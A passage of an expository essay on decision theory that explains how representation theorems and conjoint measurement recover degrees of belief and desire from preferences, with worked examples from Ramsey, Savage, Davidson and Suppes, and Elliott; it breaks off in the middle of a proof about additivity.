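# Conjoint Measurement of Belief and Desire: Whether Each Has Meaning on Its Own

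## Preferences, expected utility and what the numbers can mean

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their choices will lead to. Its standard version, expected-utility theory, describes a person with two functions. The belief function gives each event a number for how confident the person is that it will happen. The desire function, which economists usually call utility, gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A decision rule combines the two into a value for each option, and the person prefers the option with the higher value.

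Theorists cannot measure a person's degrees of belief or desire directly, so they infer both from the person's preferences, and usually more than one combination fits. For example, someone who turns down a gamble may doubt that they will win or may not much want the prize. Conjoint measurement is the branch of measurement theory that assigns numbers to several quantities from the single ordering they jointly produce. People who agree about the mathematics still disagree about whether a belief function means anything without the desire function paired with it, or vice versa.

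Frank Ramsey first showed how to recover both probabilities and utilities from preferences, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Leonard Savage built a more general theory on the same idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranks propositions, rather than acts as Savage's theory does. The classic treatment of measurement, for both physical and psychological quantities, is the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. Edward Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024) joins the two lines of work by treating belief and desire explicitly as a case of conjoint measurement.

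### A decision and its parts

Savage explains his terms with an omelet. A cook finds five good eggs in a bowl and, beside it, a sixth egg, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The states, or ways the world might be, are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. An event is any set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the cook, and can involve money, health, the approval of friends or even the will of God. For Savage, an act is just an assignment of a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one.

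The table shows two of Savage's three acts (the third is to throw the egg away). The consequences are his, but the numbers are invented. The column headings show the probabilities, and the numbers in brackets show how much the cook wants each consequence.

| Act | Egg is good (0.9) | Egg is rotten (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
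| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |

The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Savage handles this by listing four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. All uncertainty goes into the states, and everything the cook cares about goes into the consequences. The belief function covers events and the desire function covers consequences, so the two have different subject matter. Savage's framework stipulates this separation, whereas Jeffrey defines both functions over the same propositions.

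The belief function in the table is a probability function: it is never negative, it adds over events that exclude each other, and it gives the certain event 1. Write p for it, u for the desire function and f(s) for the consequence of act f in state s. The expected utility of f is then

EU(f) = p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)),

and the expected-utility rule is that a person prefers f to g exactly when EU(f) is greater than EU(g). For the two acts in the table:

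- Bowl: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- Saucer: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8

This cook narrowly prefers the bowl. Suppose a second cook prefers the saucer. The second cook may trust the egg less. With a probability of 0.8 that the egg is good, the expected utility is 8.0 for the bowl and 8.6 for the saucer. Or the second cook may trust the egg just as much but hate waste, and put the loss of five good eggs at −5 instead of 0. The bowl then comes to 8.5 and the saucer stays at 8.8. Either difference is enough to reverse the preference, so the preference alone does not show which one is responsible. Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004), describes Ramsey's problem as that of "untangling the respective contributions" of belief and desire to choice.

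Further preferences help to tell the possible cooks apart. Each cook could be offered a choice between two chances at a prize unrelated to omelets. One is a bet that wins if the egg is good, and the other is a lottery with an 85 per cent chance of winning. The cook who thinks the egg has a 0.9 probability of being good takes the bet, and the cook who puts it at 0.8 takes the lottery. Ramsey's and Savage's methods are systematic versions of this test. It works only if the cook follows the expected-utility rule and wants the prize equally whether the egg is good or rotten, and both assumptions are open to challenge.

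Savage thought it very important that decisions between acts, not introspection, should settle what a person prefers, at least in principle. Elliott treats preference as a psychological relation for which choices are fallible evidence. The course-notes chapter *Preference* distinguishes preference from choice because offering someone a choice changes what they believe. A person who faces a gamble between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano can infer that one or the other is about to come true, which they had no reason to think before. In what follows, a person's preferences are therefore their present ranking of acts, whether or not anyone ever offers them the choice.

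### What a representation theorem proves

A representation is a belief function, a desire function and a decision rule that together reproduce a person's preferences. A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting certain conditions, called axioms, always have a representation. One of Savage's axioms is that any two acts are comparable and that someone who prefers neither f to g nor g to h does not prefer f to h. The existence part of the theorem shows that if preferences meet all the axioms, the expected-utility rule yields exactly those preferences for at least one pair of a probability function and a desire function.

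The uniqueness part describes how any two such representations are related. In theorems of Ramsey's and Savage's type, the probability function is unique, while the desire function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, doubling every number in the omelet table and adding 30 gives the four consequences values of 50, 30, 48 and 44. The bowl then comes to 48 and the saucer to 47.6. Each total is twice the old one plus 30, so the order of the acts cannot change.

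Uniqueness this strong requires a very rich set of preferences. Given the desire numbers in the table, the bowl is worth 10p and the saucer 9p + 7(1 − p), where p is the probability that the egg is good. The cook's preference for the bowl therefore implies that p exceeds 0.875, but doesn't give its exact value. To get exact values, theorists add what measurement theory calls structural axioms, which guarantee that there are enough acts and consequences to compare. Savage's theorem, for example, requires infinitely many states. *Preference* points out that nobody can seriously regard such conditions as demands of rationality. Elliott answers that they mostly serve to make the numbers exact, and that one can often get tight bounds without them. That seems right when the preferences aren't rich enough, but it doesn't help with a person who follows a different decision rule.

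Another of Elliott's warnings about uniqueness results matters more for the meaning of belief. Many of these results cover only representations of a particular form, so showing that only one probability function fits the preferences does not show that only one belief function does. Suppose the cook's confidence in the two states is 9 and 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. These numbers do not add to 1, so they are not probabilities, but the same formula gives 90 for the bowl and 88 for the saucer and still ranks every pair of acts as before. If the decision rule can change too, there are even more alternatives. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda pointed out that unless one simply assumes the expected-utility framework, preferences that satisfy its axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

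### Scales, and what "meaningful" means

A quantity can be definite even when different numbers represent it equally well. A pencil has the same length whether we record it as 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches. Measurement theorists classify numerical scales by how much the numbers can change without losing information.

| Scale | Permitted change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | order | a ranking of drinks |
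| Interval | positive affine transformation | order, ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiplication by a positive number | order, ratios of differences, ratios | length in centimetres or inches |

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so the ratio of two temperatures depends on which one is used. The highest temperature on record is 50.7 °C in Australia and 19.8 °C in Antarctica, and the first figure is more than double the second. In Fahrenheit the figures are 123 and 68, and the first is less than double the second. On both scales, however, the Australian record lies just over halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water. Ratios of lengths are the same in any unit, so an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches and in light years.

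A numerical feature is *meaningful*, in the sense of measurement theory, if it is the same in every permitted representation of the thing measured. The ratio of two lengths is meaningful, unlike the ratio of two Celsius temperatures. In the omelet table, with desire measured on an interval scale, neither the value of 10 for the six-egg omelet nor the ratio of one consequence's value to another's is meaningful. But it is meaningful that the sixth egg matters twice as much to the cook as the washing-up. Having to wash the saucer lowers the value by 1 (from 10 to 9), and losing the sixth egg lowers it by 2 (from 9 to 7). If we double every value and add 30, these differences become 2 and 4, so the second is still twice the first.

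Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that desire had even this much structure. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe the choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If only the order of the numbers had meaning, expected utility would be useless. Replacing the cook's 10, 9, 7 and 0 with 10, 9.9, 9 and 0 preserves their order, but raises the saucer to 9.81, so that it beats the bowl. Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, answered that choices under uncertainty provide more information than choices between certainties. If the tea drinker is indifferent between coffee for sure and a fair coin toss for tea or milk, coffee must lie midway between the other two, which fits 3, 2 and 1 but rules out 100, 0 and −8. This argument assumes that the drinker is as confident of heads as of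 tails, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure desire by itself.

Which representations are permitted is partly a matter of convention. Elliott describes a scale on which an object of *n* metres measures 2ⁿ "schmetres", so one metre is 2 schmetres, two metres are 4, and four metres are 16. On this scale, laying rods end to end corresponds to multiplying their numbers instead of adding them, and "twice as long" becomes "the square of". Ratios of the numbers therefore no longer represent ratios of length. Elliott concludes that a feature is meaningful only relative to a choice of numerical format. For belief and desire, that format includes the decision rule.

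### Three questions about separate meaning

We can measure length without relying on any other quantity, by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third. Krantz and his colleagues give an example in which two quantities are measured together. Heat and humidity both add to discomfort, and if a certain rise in heat is exactly as unpleasant as a certain rise in humidity, we can treat the two steps as equal. By matching steps in this way, we can build numerical scales for both factors from a single ranking of days by discomfort. Elliott calls the resulting numbers a "package deal", because the size of a step in heat is here the size of its effect on discomfort, compared with the effect of humidity. He likewise holds that in decision theory we have to interpret the belief function, the desire function and the decision rule together. However, heat can also be measured with thermometers,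 and it is disputed whether belief can be measured in any comparable way that doesn't go through preference.

To ask whether belief or desire is "individually meaningful" is to run together three questions:

- Can a theorist determine one function from preferences without determining the other?
- Can a theorist change one function, with preferences kept the same, without changing the other function or the rule?
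- Does each function correspond to a separate psychological state?

Once the axioms and the rule are in place, mathematics can settle the questions about determining and changing the functions, but not the one about psychological states. Elliott's 2026 draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, sets out the two main positions on that question in much these terms. Realists hold that belief and desire functions represent psychological states that help to cause preferences. On their view, the cook prefers the bowl partly because the cook is confident about the egg. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that the functions only summarise patterns in them. On their view, assigning the cook a probability of 0.9 just describes how the cook ranks acts. Philosophers typically favour the psychological reading, as Okasha notes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*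 (2015), whereas approaches that start from preference are standard in economics.

A case from the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek shows that preferences can determine a desire function without determining a belief function. A Zen monk is indifferent between all consequences. In the kitchen example, we can give every consequence the value 5. If the egg is good with probability 0.9, each act is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If the probability is 0.2, each act is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. A theorist can determine the monk's desire function without knowing anything about the monk's beliefs. The function is constant because the monk is indifferent even between consequences that are certain to happen. But the theorist can't recover the belief function, because any other probability function would fit the same preferences, desire function and rule. The monk may well still have an opinion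 about the egg. One such monk could have smelled it and be nearly sure that it is rotten while another expects it to be good, and their preferences would not reveal this psychological difference.

Eriksson and Hájek use the monk against the thesis that degrees of belief consist only in preferences. A constructivist could reply that the two monks would rank acts differently if they began to care about breakfast. But some present difference between the monks must explain why they would then diverge, and that difference is close to what realists mean by belief. Elliott, a realist, says roughly that to have a certain degree of belief is to be in a state that typically influences preferences in a certain way, even if it doesn't influence the monk's.

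The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a cook's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Given the expected-utility rule, exactly one probability function fits them. A constructivist can accept this and still deny that the function represents a separate state of mind. Zynda makes the general point that someone who can be represented as having subjective probabilities does not necessarily have them. The order of steps in the proof doesn't settle the question either. Ramsey's theorem constructs the desire function first and derives the belief function from it, but Elliott considers it a fallacy to infer from this order that beliefs themselves depend on desires or preferences.

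## How two quantities are measured from one ranking

### Adding two factors

Suppose that only heat and humidity affect the earlier ranking of days by discomfort. In *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964), Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when such a ranking yields a numerical scale for each factor. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits all three.

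The method starts from one ranking of days by discomfort, where each day combines a level of heat with a level of humidity. The aim is to assign a number h to each level of heat and a number w to each level of humidity, so that one day is at least as uncomfortable as another exactly when its total h + w is at least as large. This doesn't require a thermometer, but the ranking has to meet four conditions.

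*Independence* means that if a hot day is worse than a warm day when both are dry, it is also worse when both are humid, and the same holds with heat and humidity exchanged. Without independence, we couldn't even rank the levels of heat, because their order would depend on the humidity.

*Double cancellation* is less obvious. The grid below ranks nine days by discomfort, from 1 (least) to 9 (most). The numbers are invented and show only the order.

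| | Dry | Damp | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hot | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Very hot | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds, but no additive scales fit this grid. The hot, dry day (3) is worse than the warm, damp one (2), so going from warm to hot must add more discomfort than going from dry to damp. The very hot, damp day (8) is worse than the hot, wet one (7), so going from hot to very hot must add more than going from damp to wet. Together, these mean that going from warm to very hot must add more than going from dry to wet. The very hot, dry day (4) should therefore be worse than the warm, wet one (5), but the ranking has them the other way round.

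Double cancellation rules out this pattern. The name comes from adding the inequalities h₂ + w₁ > h₁ + w₂ and h₃ + w₂ > h₂ + w₃. Both h₂ and w₂ appear on each side of the sum and cancel, which leaves h₃ + w₁ > h₁ + w₃.

If we swap the 4 and the 5, additive scales exist. For example, heat can take the values 0, 8 and 13, and humidity 0, 6 and 10. But the values 0, 9 and 14 for heat and 0, 7 and 11 for humidity produce the same ranking, and no change of zero point or unit turns one set of numbers into the other. A ranking of nine days with no ties isn't enough to determine the sizes of the steps.

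*Solvability* guarantees that, at least within a suitable range, we can match the discomfort of any day exactly at a different temperature by adjusting the humidity, or at a different humidity by adjusting the temperature. These ties let us build a scale of heat in equal steps. We first find the temperature at which a dry day is exactly as bad as a warm, damp one. The rise from warm to this temperature has the same effect on discomfort as the step from dry to damp, so we number warm 0 and this temperature 1. Next we find the temperature at which a dry day is exactly as bad as a damp day at temperature 1, and number that 2. Repeating this extends the scale, with the step from dry to damp as its unit. A smaller step in humidity gives a finer scale.

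The *Archimedean condition* ensures that a ladder of equal steps, however small, eventually passes any level within the range. Otherwise some rises in heat would be infinitely large compared with others, and ordinary numbers could not represent them.

If a ranking meets all four conditions, additive scales for both factors exist. Any other pair of additive scales comes from multiplying both by the same positive number and then adding a constant to each. The constants can differ, so each scale has its own zero point, but the two share a unit. If we double only the heat numbers, from 0, 8 and 13 to 0, 16 and 26, the hot, dry day scores 16 and the warm, wet day still scores 10, even though the warm, wet day is more uncomfortable. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* treats uniqueness as a separate question when there are only finitely many levels, because the steps between levels can't then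 be made ever finer.

### Bets with a single prize

A bet of the form "prize x if E, otherwise nothing" also combines two factors, namely how confident the person is in the event E and how much they want x. If nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of the bet is p(E)u(x). This is a product, whereas Luce and Tukey's theorem is about sums, but logarithms turn the one into the other:

log(p(E)u(x)) = log p(E) + log u(x).

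Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the bets. So if every event has some chance of happening, every prize is better than nothing, and there are enough events and prizes for solvability, the theorem applies to log p and log u. Multiplying both logarithms by r raises p and u to the power r, and adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a constant. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the same freedom for the products found in classical physics, where any two representations differ by a positive factor and a positive power. If we assign the certain event the number 1, we can no longer multiply p by a constant, but we can still choose the unit of u and raise both functions to a common power.

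For example, someone gives E a probability of 0.25 and F a probability of 0.5, and values a piano at 16 and a bicycle at 8. They are indifferent between winning the piano if E happens and winning the bicycle if F happens, because 0.25 × 16 = 0.5 × 8 = 4. If we take the square roots of all four numbers, the piano bet comes to 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the bicycle bet to about 0.71 × 2.83, which is also 2. All other comparisons between single-prize bets also stay the same, because each bet's new value is the square root of its old one. If we take the square roots of the probabilities alone, the piano bet comes to 8 and the bicycle bet to about 5.7, so the indifference is lost unless we transform the values in the same way.

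These bets therefore can't distinguish a person who doubts E and wants the piano twice as much as the bicycle from a person who is more confident of E and wants the piano only 1.41 times as much. This means the claim that the first person is half as confident in E as in F isn't meaningful here. Both representations put the events and prizes in the same order, and in both the number for E is the square of the number for F (0.25 = 0.5² and 0.5 ≈ 0.71²).

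Requiring belief to add over exclusive events removes this freedom. If E has a probability of 0.25, its complement has a probability of 0.75, and the two add to 1. Their square roots add to about 1.37, and their squares add to about 0.63. Any power below 1 makes the sum too large, and any power above 1 makes it too small. Fixing the power requires only one event that the person considers neither impossible nor certain, and only one part of additivity, the *complement rule*, which is that belief in an event and belief in its complement add to 1.

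A similar problem arises with momentum, which is mass times velocity. Multiplying the squares of mass and velocity would rank moving objects in the same order, so the ranking alone cannot distinguish mass from its square. Weighing objects together can. Objects of 2 and 3 kilograms together balance one of 5 kilograms, but their squares, 4 and 9, do not add to 25. Combining two mutually exclusive events plays the same role for belief, because their probabilities add as masses do.

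Preferences among single-prize bets are all consistent with the square roots, so they give no evidence that additivity is more than a convention. Preferences involving bets with a prize on each side do, provided we keep the rule of multiplying belief by desire and adding the results. For example, "the piano if E, the bicycle otherwise" has an expected utility of 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10, so the person is indifferent between this bet and a sure prize worth 10. If we use square roots throughout, the bet scores about 4.45 and the sure prize about 3.16, which no longer matches the person's indifference.

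### Ramsey's order: utility before probability

Ramsey's method uses bets that give one prize if an event happens and another if it doesn't. It determines the whole utility function before most of the probabilities. The method starts with an event that the person believes to degree one half, which Ramsey has to identify from the person's preferences alone.

Suppose that a cook would rather have a frying pan than a tea towel. We look for a proposition N such that the cook is indifferent between "pan if N, towel otherwise" and "towel if N, pan otherwise". By the expected-utility rule,

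p(N)u(pan) + (1 − p(N))u(towel) = p(N)u(towel) + (1 − p(N))u(pan),

which simplifies to (2p(N) − 1)(u(pan) − u(towel)) = 0. The cook prefers the pan, so the second bracket is not zero, and p(N) must be one half. We don't have to know how much the cook prefers it. Strictly speaking, the indifference shows only that the cook is as confident in N as in its negation. The value of one half comes from the complement rule, which Ramsey's definition presupposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out.

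The test also assumes that the cook doesn't care about N itself. Ramsey calls a proposition *ethically neutral* if whether it is true makes no difference to how much the person values anything else that might come with it. The term has nothing to do with morality. *Preference* uses the proposition that the number of stars is even, which most people would be equally happy to find true or false.

A football supporter shows what can go wrong. Champagne is worth 10 to the supporter if the team wins but only 6 if it loses, and beer is worth 2 either way. The supporter is indifferent between "champagne if we win, beer if we lose" and "beer if we win, champagne if we lose". Ramsey's test would put the probability of a win at one half, but the true figure is one third:

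- Champagne if we win: ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 2 = 4⅔
- Champagne if we lose: ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 6 = 4⅔

The supporter expects a defeat, and the lower value of champagne after a defeat exactly makes up for that.

Ramsey had a further reason to require neutrality. His prizes are mostly entire possible worlds, which settle everything, including who wins the match. We can't offer a world in which the team wins as the prize for losing. We can only offer a similar world in which the team loses, and that world may be better or worse unless the result is neutral. Elliott avoids this problem differently in his version of the theorem. He admits only gambles whose prizes already include the condition on which the person receives them, and he swaps prizes of equal value instead of identical prizes. For the supporter, we might replace champagne after a defeat with a weekend away after a defeat, if that is also worth 10.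 Indifference would then show that the probability of a win is one half.

The next step is to measure utility. We can choose two values freely, so let the tea towel be worth 0 and the frying pan 4. The other prizes then follow from the cook's preferences:

- The cook is indifferent between a jug and "towel if N, pan otherwise". The jug is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2.
- The cook is indifferent between a whisk and "towel if N, jug otherwise". The whisk is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1.
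- The cook is indifferent between "towel if N, mixer otherwise" and "jug if N, pan otherwise". The second gamble is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3, so the mixer is worth 6.

The last case shows how to extend the scale beyond the two prizes we began with, and how half-and-half gambles measure differences in utility. Going from the towel to the jug under N exactly makes up for going from the mixer to the pan under not-N. The cook is equally confident in N and not-N, so the probabilities cancel and the two differences in utility are equal.

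This is additive conjoint measurement again, with the prize under N and the prize under not-N in place of heat and humidity. Suppes and Winet observe in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* that a chance event which stays fixed plays no formal role in their axioms. It matters only to one way of interpreting "this difference in utility is as large as that one". One could obtain such comparisons another way and use the same mathematics without mentioning probability.

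Half-and-half gambles also rule out the square roots that single-prize bets allowed. The jug, at 2, lies midway between the towel, at 0, and the pan, at 4. Their square roots are 1.41, 0 and 2, and 1.41 is not midway between 0 and 2. So we can no longer raise the numbers to a common power, even though the only belief we have measured so far is the one in N.

With the utilities in hand, we can find the probability of any other event. Suppose that the cook is indifferent between the jug and "mixer if it rains tomorrow, towel otherwise". Writing R for rain, we have u(jug) = p(R)u(mixer) + (1 − p(R))u(towel), and therefore

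p(R) = (u(jug) − u(towel)) / (u(mixer) − u(towel)) = (2 − 0)/(6 − 0) = ⅓.

The probability is a ratio of utility differences, and such ratios don't depend on the zero point or unit of utility. A theorem of this type can therefore determine probability uniquely while leaving utility on an interval scale.

Gambles with other prizes must imply the same probability of rain. "Pan if it rains, whisk otherwise" is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, so the cook should be indifferent between this gamble and the jug. If the cook prefers the jug, the two sets of prizes imply different probabilities of rain, and no single number represents the cook's belief under the expected-utility rule. Ramsey therefore needs an axiom to exclude such cases. If no available prize is exactly as good as the mixer bet, the ranking still gives a range for the probability. For example, if the cook ranked the mixer bet between the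 whisk and the jug, the probability of rain would lie between one sixth and one third.

### A finite version with equal spacing

Ramsey's theory and Savage's both require infinitely many choices. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) wanted a theory that experimenters could apply. They therefore used a finite list of outcomes and required neighbouring outcomes to be equally far apart in utility. If a person ranks five such outcomes, we can assign them utilities from 1 to 5. We can use half-belief gambles to check that the spacing is equal.

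Davidson and Suppes also never make anyone choose between a gamble and a sure thing. Some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, so such a choice would reflect that attitude as well as the value of the prizes. If both options are gambles and the attitude adds the same amount to each, it cancels. Davidson and Suppes concede that this assumption doesn't capture all the complexities of gambling. The restriction also means that it takes at least five outcomes to guarantee an interval scale.

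Their way of finding probabilities compares what the person would gain and lose by switching from one gamble to another. Take outcomes worth 4, 8, −8 and 12, and suppose the person is indifferent between these gambles:

| Gamble | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 |
| B | −8 | 12 |

Switching from A to B loses 12 if E happens and gains 4 if it doesn't. The person is indifferent, so 12p(E) = 4(1 − p(E)), and p(E) is one quarter. Both gambles are then worth 7.

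In this system the belief function is unique even though it needn't be additive over all exclusive events. Davidson and Suppes prove that it is never negative, gives the certain event 1, obeys the complement rule and gives an event at least as much as any part of it. But with a finite list of equally spaced outcomes, the function can take only certain fractions as values. With four or five outcomes, for example, two exclusive events can have the values ¼ and ⅖, but no event can have their sum, 13/20. The complement rule is enough for uniqueness, as it was for removing the common power from single-prize bets.

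### Savage's order: probability before utility

Savage starts with *comparative confidence*, the relation of being at least as confident in one event as in another, and infers it from preferences between bets. Suppose one bet gives the better of two prizes if E happens and the worse one otherwise, and a second bet does the same with F. A person is at least as confident in E as in F if they like the first bet at least as much as the second for every pair of prizes in which they prefer one to the other. The cook is more confident of rain than of rolling a six if they would rather win the pan on rain than on a six, and would also rather bet on rain with every other such pair of prizes.

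The definition works only if the choice of prize doesn't affect which event a person bets on. If a cook bets on rain when the prize is a pan but on the six when the prize is a mixer, Savage's definition doesn't rank her confidence in the two events. One of his axioms rules out such preferences. The prize must also be equally attractive whichever event occurs, as with the bet on the egg, which resembles Ramsey's demand for neutrality.

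*Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* explains that Savage's first five axioms make the ordering of events behave like an ordering by probability. Any two events are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive. No event ranks below the impossible one, and the certain event ranks above it. If G excludes both E and F, the person is at least as confident in "E or G" as in "F or G" exactly when they are at least as confident in E as in F.

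This last property is additivity stated without numbers. It comes from the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their consequences differ. A bet on "E or G" and a bet on "F or G" pay the same if G happens, so we can replace the payment under G with the worse prize in both bets without changing the preference. The choice is then between a bet on E and a bet on F.

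An ordering of events can still fit many probability functions. If the cook has compared only rain with no rain and considers rain less likely, any probability of rain below one half fits. Sometimes a few comparisons are enough to determine a single function. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four states. A person is as confident in the first as in the other three together, and equally confident in each of those three. The only probabilities that fit are ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙.

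Savage guarantees a unique answer by requiring that the person can divide the possibilities as finely as they like, which takes infinitely many states. For example, the cook might be equally confident in each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. If the cook is more confident of rain than of a set of 341 sequences, but less confident of it than of a set of 342, the probability of rain lies between 0.3330 and 0.3340. With twenty tosses, the gap shrinks to less than a millionth.

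He derives utilities only after the events have probabilities. Acts then become lotteries with known chances, and he can measure prizes much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Suppose the towel is worth 0 and the mixer 6. The cook is indifferent between the jug and "mixer if it rains, towel otherwise", and the probability of rain is one third, so the jug is worth ⅓ × 6 = 2.

### Whether the order of solving shows a priority

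The jug has now appeared in both constructions, with the same indifference each time. In the notation used above, with the towel at 0, the indifference says that

u(jug) = p(R)u(mixer).

Ramsey starts with the two utilities and solves for p(R). Savage starts with p(R) and, with the mixer fixed at 6, solves for u(jug). If the cook satisfies both sets of axioms, the two methods must agree, because only one probability function fits the cook's preferences under the expected-utility rule. Being able to solve an equation for either unknown doesn't show that one depends on the other. Elliott's objection to inferring a priority from Ramsey's proof applies equally to Savage's.

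Both methods rely on both quantities from the start, and postpone only assigning numbers to the one they don't measure first. To compare differences in utility, Ramsey needs an event in which the cook is exactly as confident as in its negation. Savage needs prizes that the cook wants to different degrees before he can compare the cook's confidence in two events.

Savage defines comparative confidence by preferences between bets, but this doesn't make belief secondary to desire, since he derives utilities from preferences too. At most, it makes belief secondary to preference. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* also points out that we don't have to take his "definition" as one. We can treat confidence as a relation in its own right, as the paper's own theorem does. We can then regard it as a substantive condition that people who are more confident in E than in F prefer to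 stake prizes on E. Unlike a definition, this condition could be false of someone.

In 1926 Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this psychological reading with one that treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. He could keep the same construction under both readings, so the construction can't have decided between them.

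The order does affect whom the method can measure. Savage's method requires a person whose comparisons of events are fine enough to fix every probability. Ramsey's can work with few events, as long as there are enough prizes to serve as a scale. The order also affects what makes a ratio of beliefs meaningful. Suppose the cook is twice as confident of rain as of rolling a six. For Savage, this can rest on the cook being as confident of rain as of rolling a five or a six, and equally confident of each number. For Ramsey, it rests on how the cook values two gambles. The cook values "mixer if it rains, towel otherwise" as much as the jug, and "mixer if a six, towel otherwise" as much as the whisk, and the jug is twice as far above the towel in value as the whisk is.

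## What can be changed while the expected-utility rule stays fixed

If we keep the expected-utility rule, there are only a few ways to change the numbers in the belief function or the desire function without altering any preference. Some of these changes are as harmless as switching from metres to inches. Others are possible only because we have too few preferences to determine the numbers.

### Units, zero points and signs

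Take desire first. Replace every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, and leave the belief function p alone. Each state then contributes p(s)(a·u(f(s)) + b) to the value of an act f. Since the probabilities add to 1, the contributions add to

a·EU(f) + b.

This keeps the acts in the same order, so every preference stays as it was.

Multiplying every probability by a positive number k, with u unchanged, turns each act's expected utility EU(f) into k·EU(f), so the order again stays the same. But adding a constant to every probability, unlike adding one to every utility, can change the order. Adding 0.1 to the probability of each state raises an act's total by 0.1 times the sum of its utilities across the states, and this sum varies from act to act. In the omelet example, the sum is 10 + 0 = 10 for the bowl and 9 + 7 = 16 for the saucer, so the bowl gains 1 and the saucer gains 1.6, which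 is enough to put the saucer ahead.

Changing the sign of belief alone or desire alone reverses the whole ranking, but changing both signs leaves it the same because (−p)(−u) = pu. The table shows each change for the cook who narrowly preferred the bowl.

| Change | Bowl | Saucer | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.8 | bowl |
| Multiply utilities by 3 and subtract 5 | 22 | 21.4 | bowl |
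| Take square roots of utilities | 2.85 | 2.96 | saucer |
| Multiply beliefs by 100 | 900 | 880 | bowl |
| Add 0.1 to both beliefs | 10 | 10.4 | saucer |
| Reverse the sign of beliefs only | −9.0 | −8.8 | saucer |
| Reverse the signs of beliefs and utilities | 9.0 | 8.8 | bowl |

In the last row, lower numbers mean more confidence and more desire. This is awkward, but it loses no information. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), describes a different reversed scale for belief. An "anti-probability" is 1 minus a probability, so the impossible event gets 1 and the certain event gets 0. Joyce considers the choice between probabilities and anti-probabilities a matter of taste, as long as we read larger anti-probabilities as less confidence. That seems right for recording beliefs, but anti-probabilities don't work in the expected-utility rule as it stands, even if we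 also reverse the sign of desire, because subtracting from 1 adds a constant as well as reversing the sign.

Decision theorists usually regard the zero point and unit of utility as arbitrary, because changing them while holding everything else fixed alters no preferences. In general, no other change to utility alone preserves all preferences. Elliott argues that, by the same reasoning, the unit of belief is arbitrary but its zero point is not. This is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the usual view of utility. If there is no real difference between valuing an omelet at 10 on one scale and at 25 on another, there is none between a confidence of 0.9 on a scale that runs to 1 and a confidence of 90 on a scale that runs to 100.

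### What the rule requires of belief

*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* identifies which features of a belief function are meaningful under a fixed rule. A feature is meaningful if all belief functions that fit the same preferences agree on it. The analysis excludes the Zen monk, whose preferences fit any beliefs.

Some features are *trivially* meaningful because the rule alone determines whether they hold, regardless of anyone's preferences. A feature is *substantively* meaningful if some people's preferences require it and other people's preferences rule it out. Only substantively meaningful features give us information about a particular person.

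Additivity is trivially meaningful. Suppose the cook's belief that the egg is rotten is 0.1, but the beliefs in "rotten, and it is raining" and "rotten, and it is dry" are 0.08 each. The weather makes no difference to what the saucer yields, so we can describe this act with two states or with three. With two, its value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8. With three, it is 0.9 × 9 + 0.08 × 7 + 0.08 × 7 = 9.22. The bowl is worth 9 either way, so the cook would prefer the bowl if we listed two states and the saucer if we listed three.

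The general proof is equally short. Let E and F exclude each other, let R be everything else, and take an act that gives the same consequence x in every state. Its value must be the same whether or not we list E and F separately, so for any belief function c,

c(E or F)u(x) + c(R)u(x) = c(E)u(x) + c(F)u(x) + c(R)u(x).

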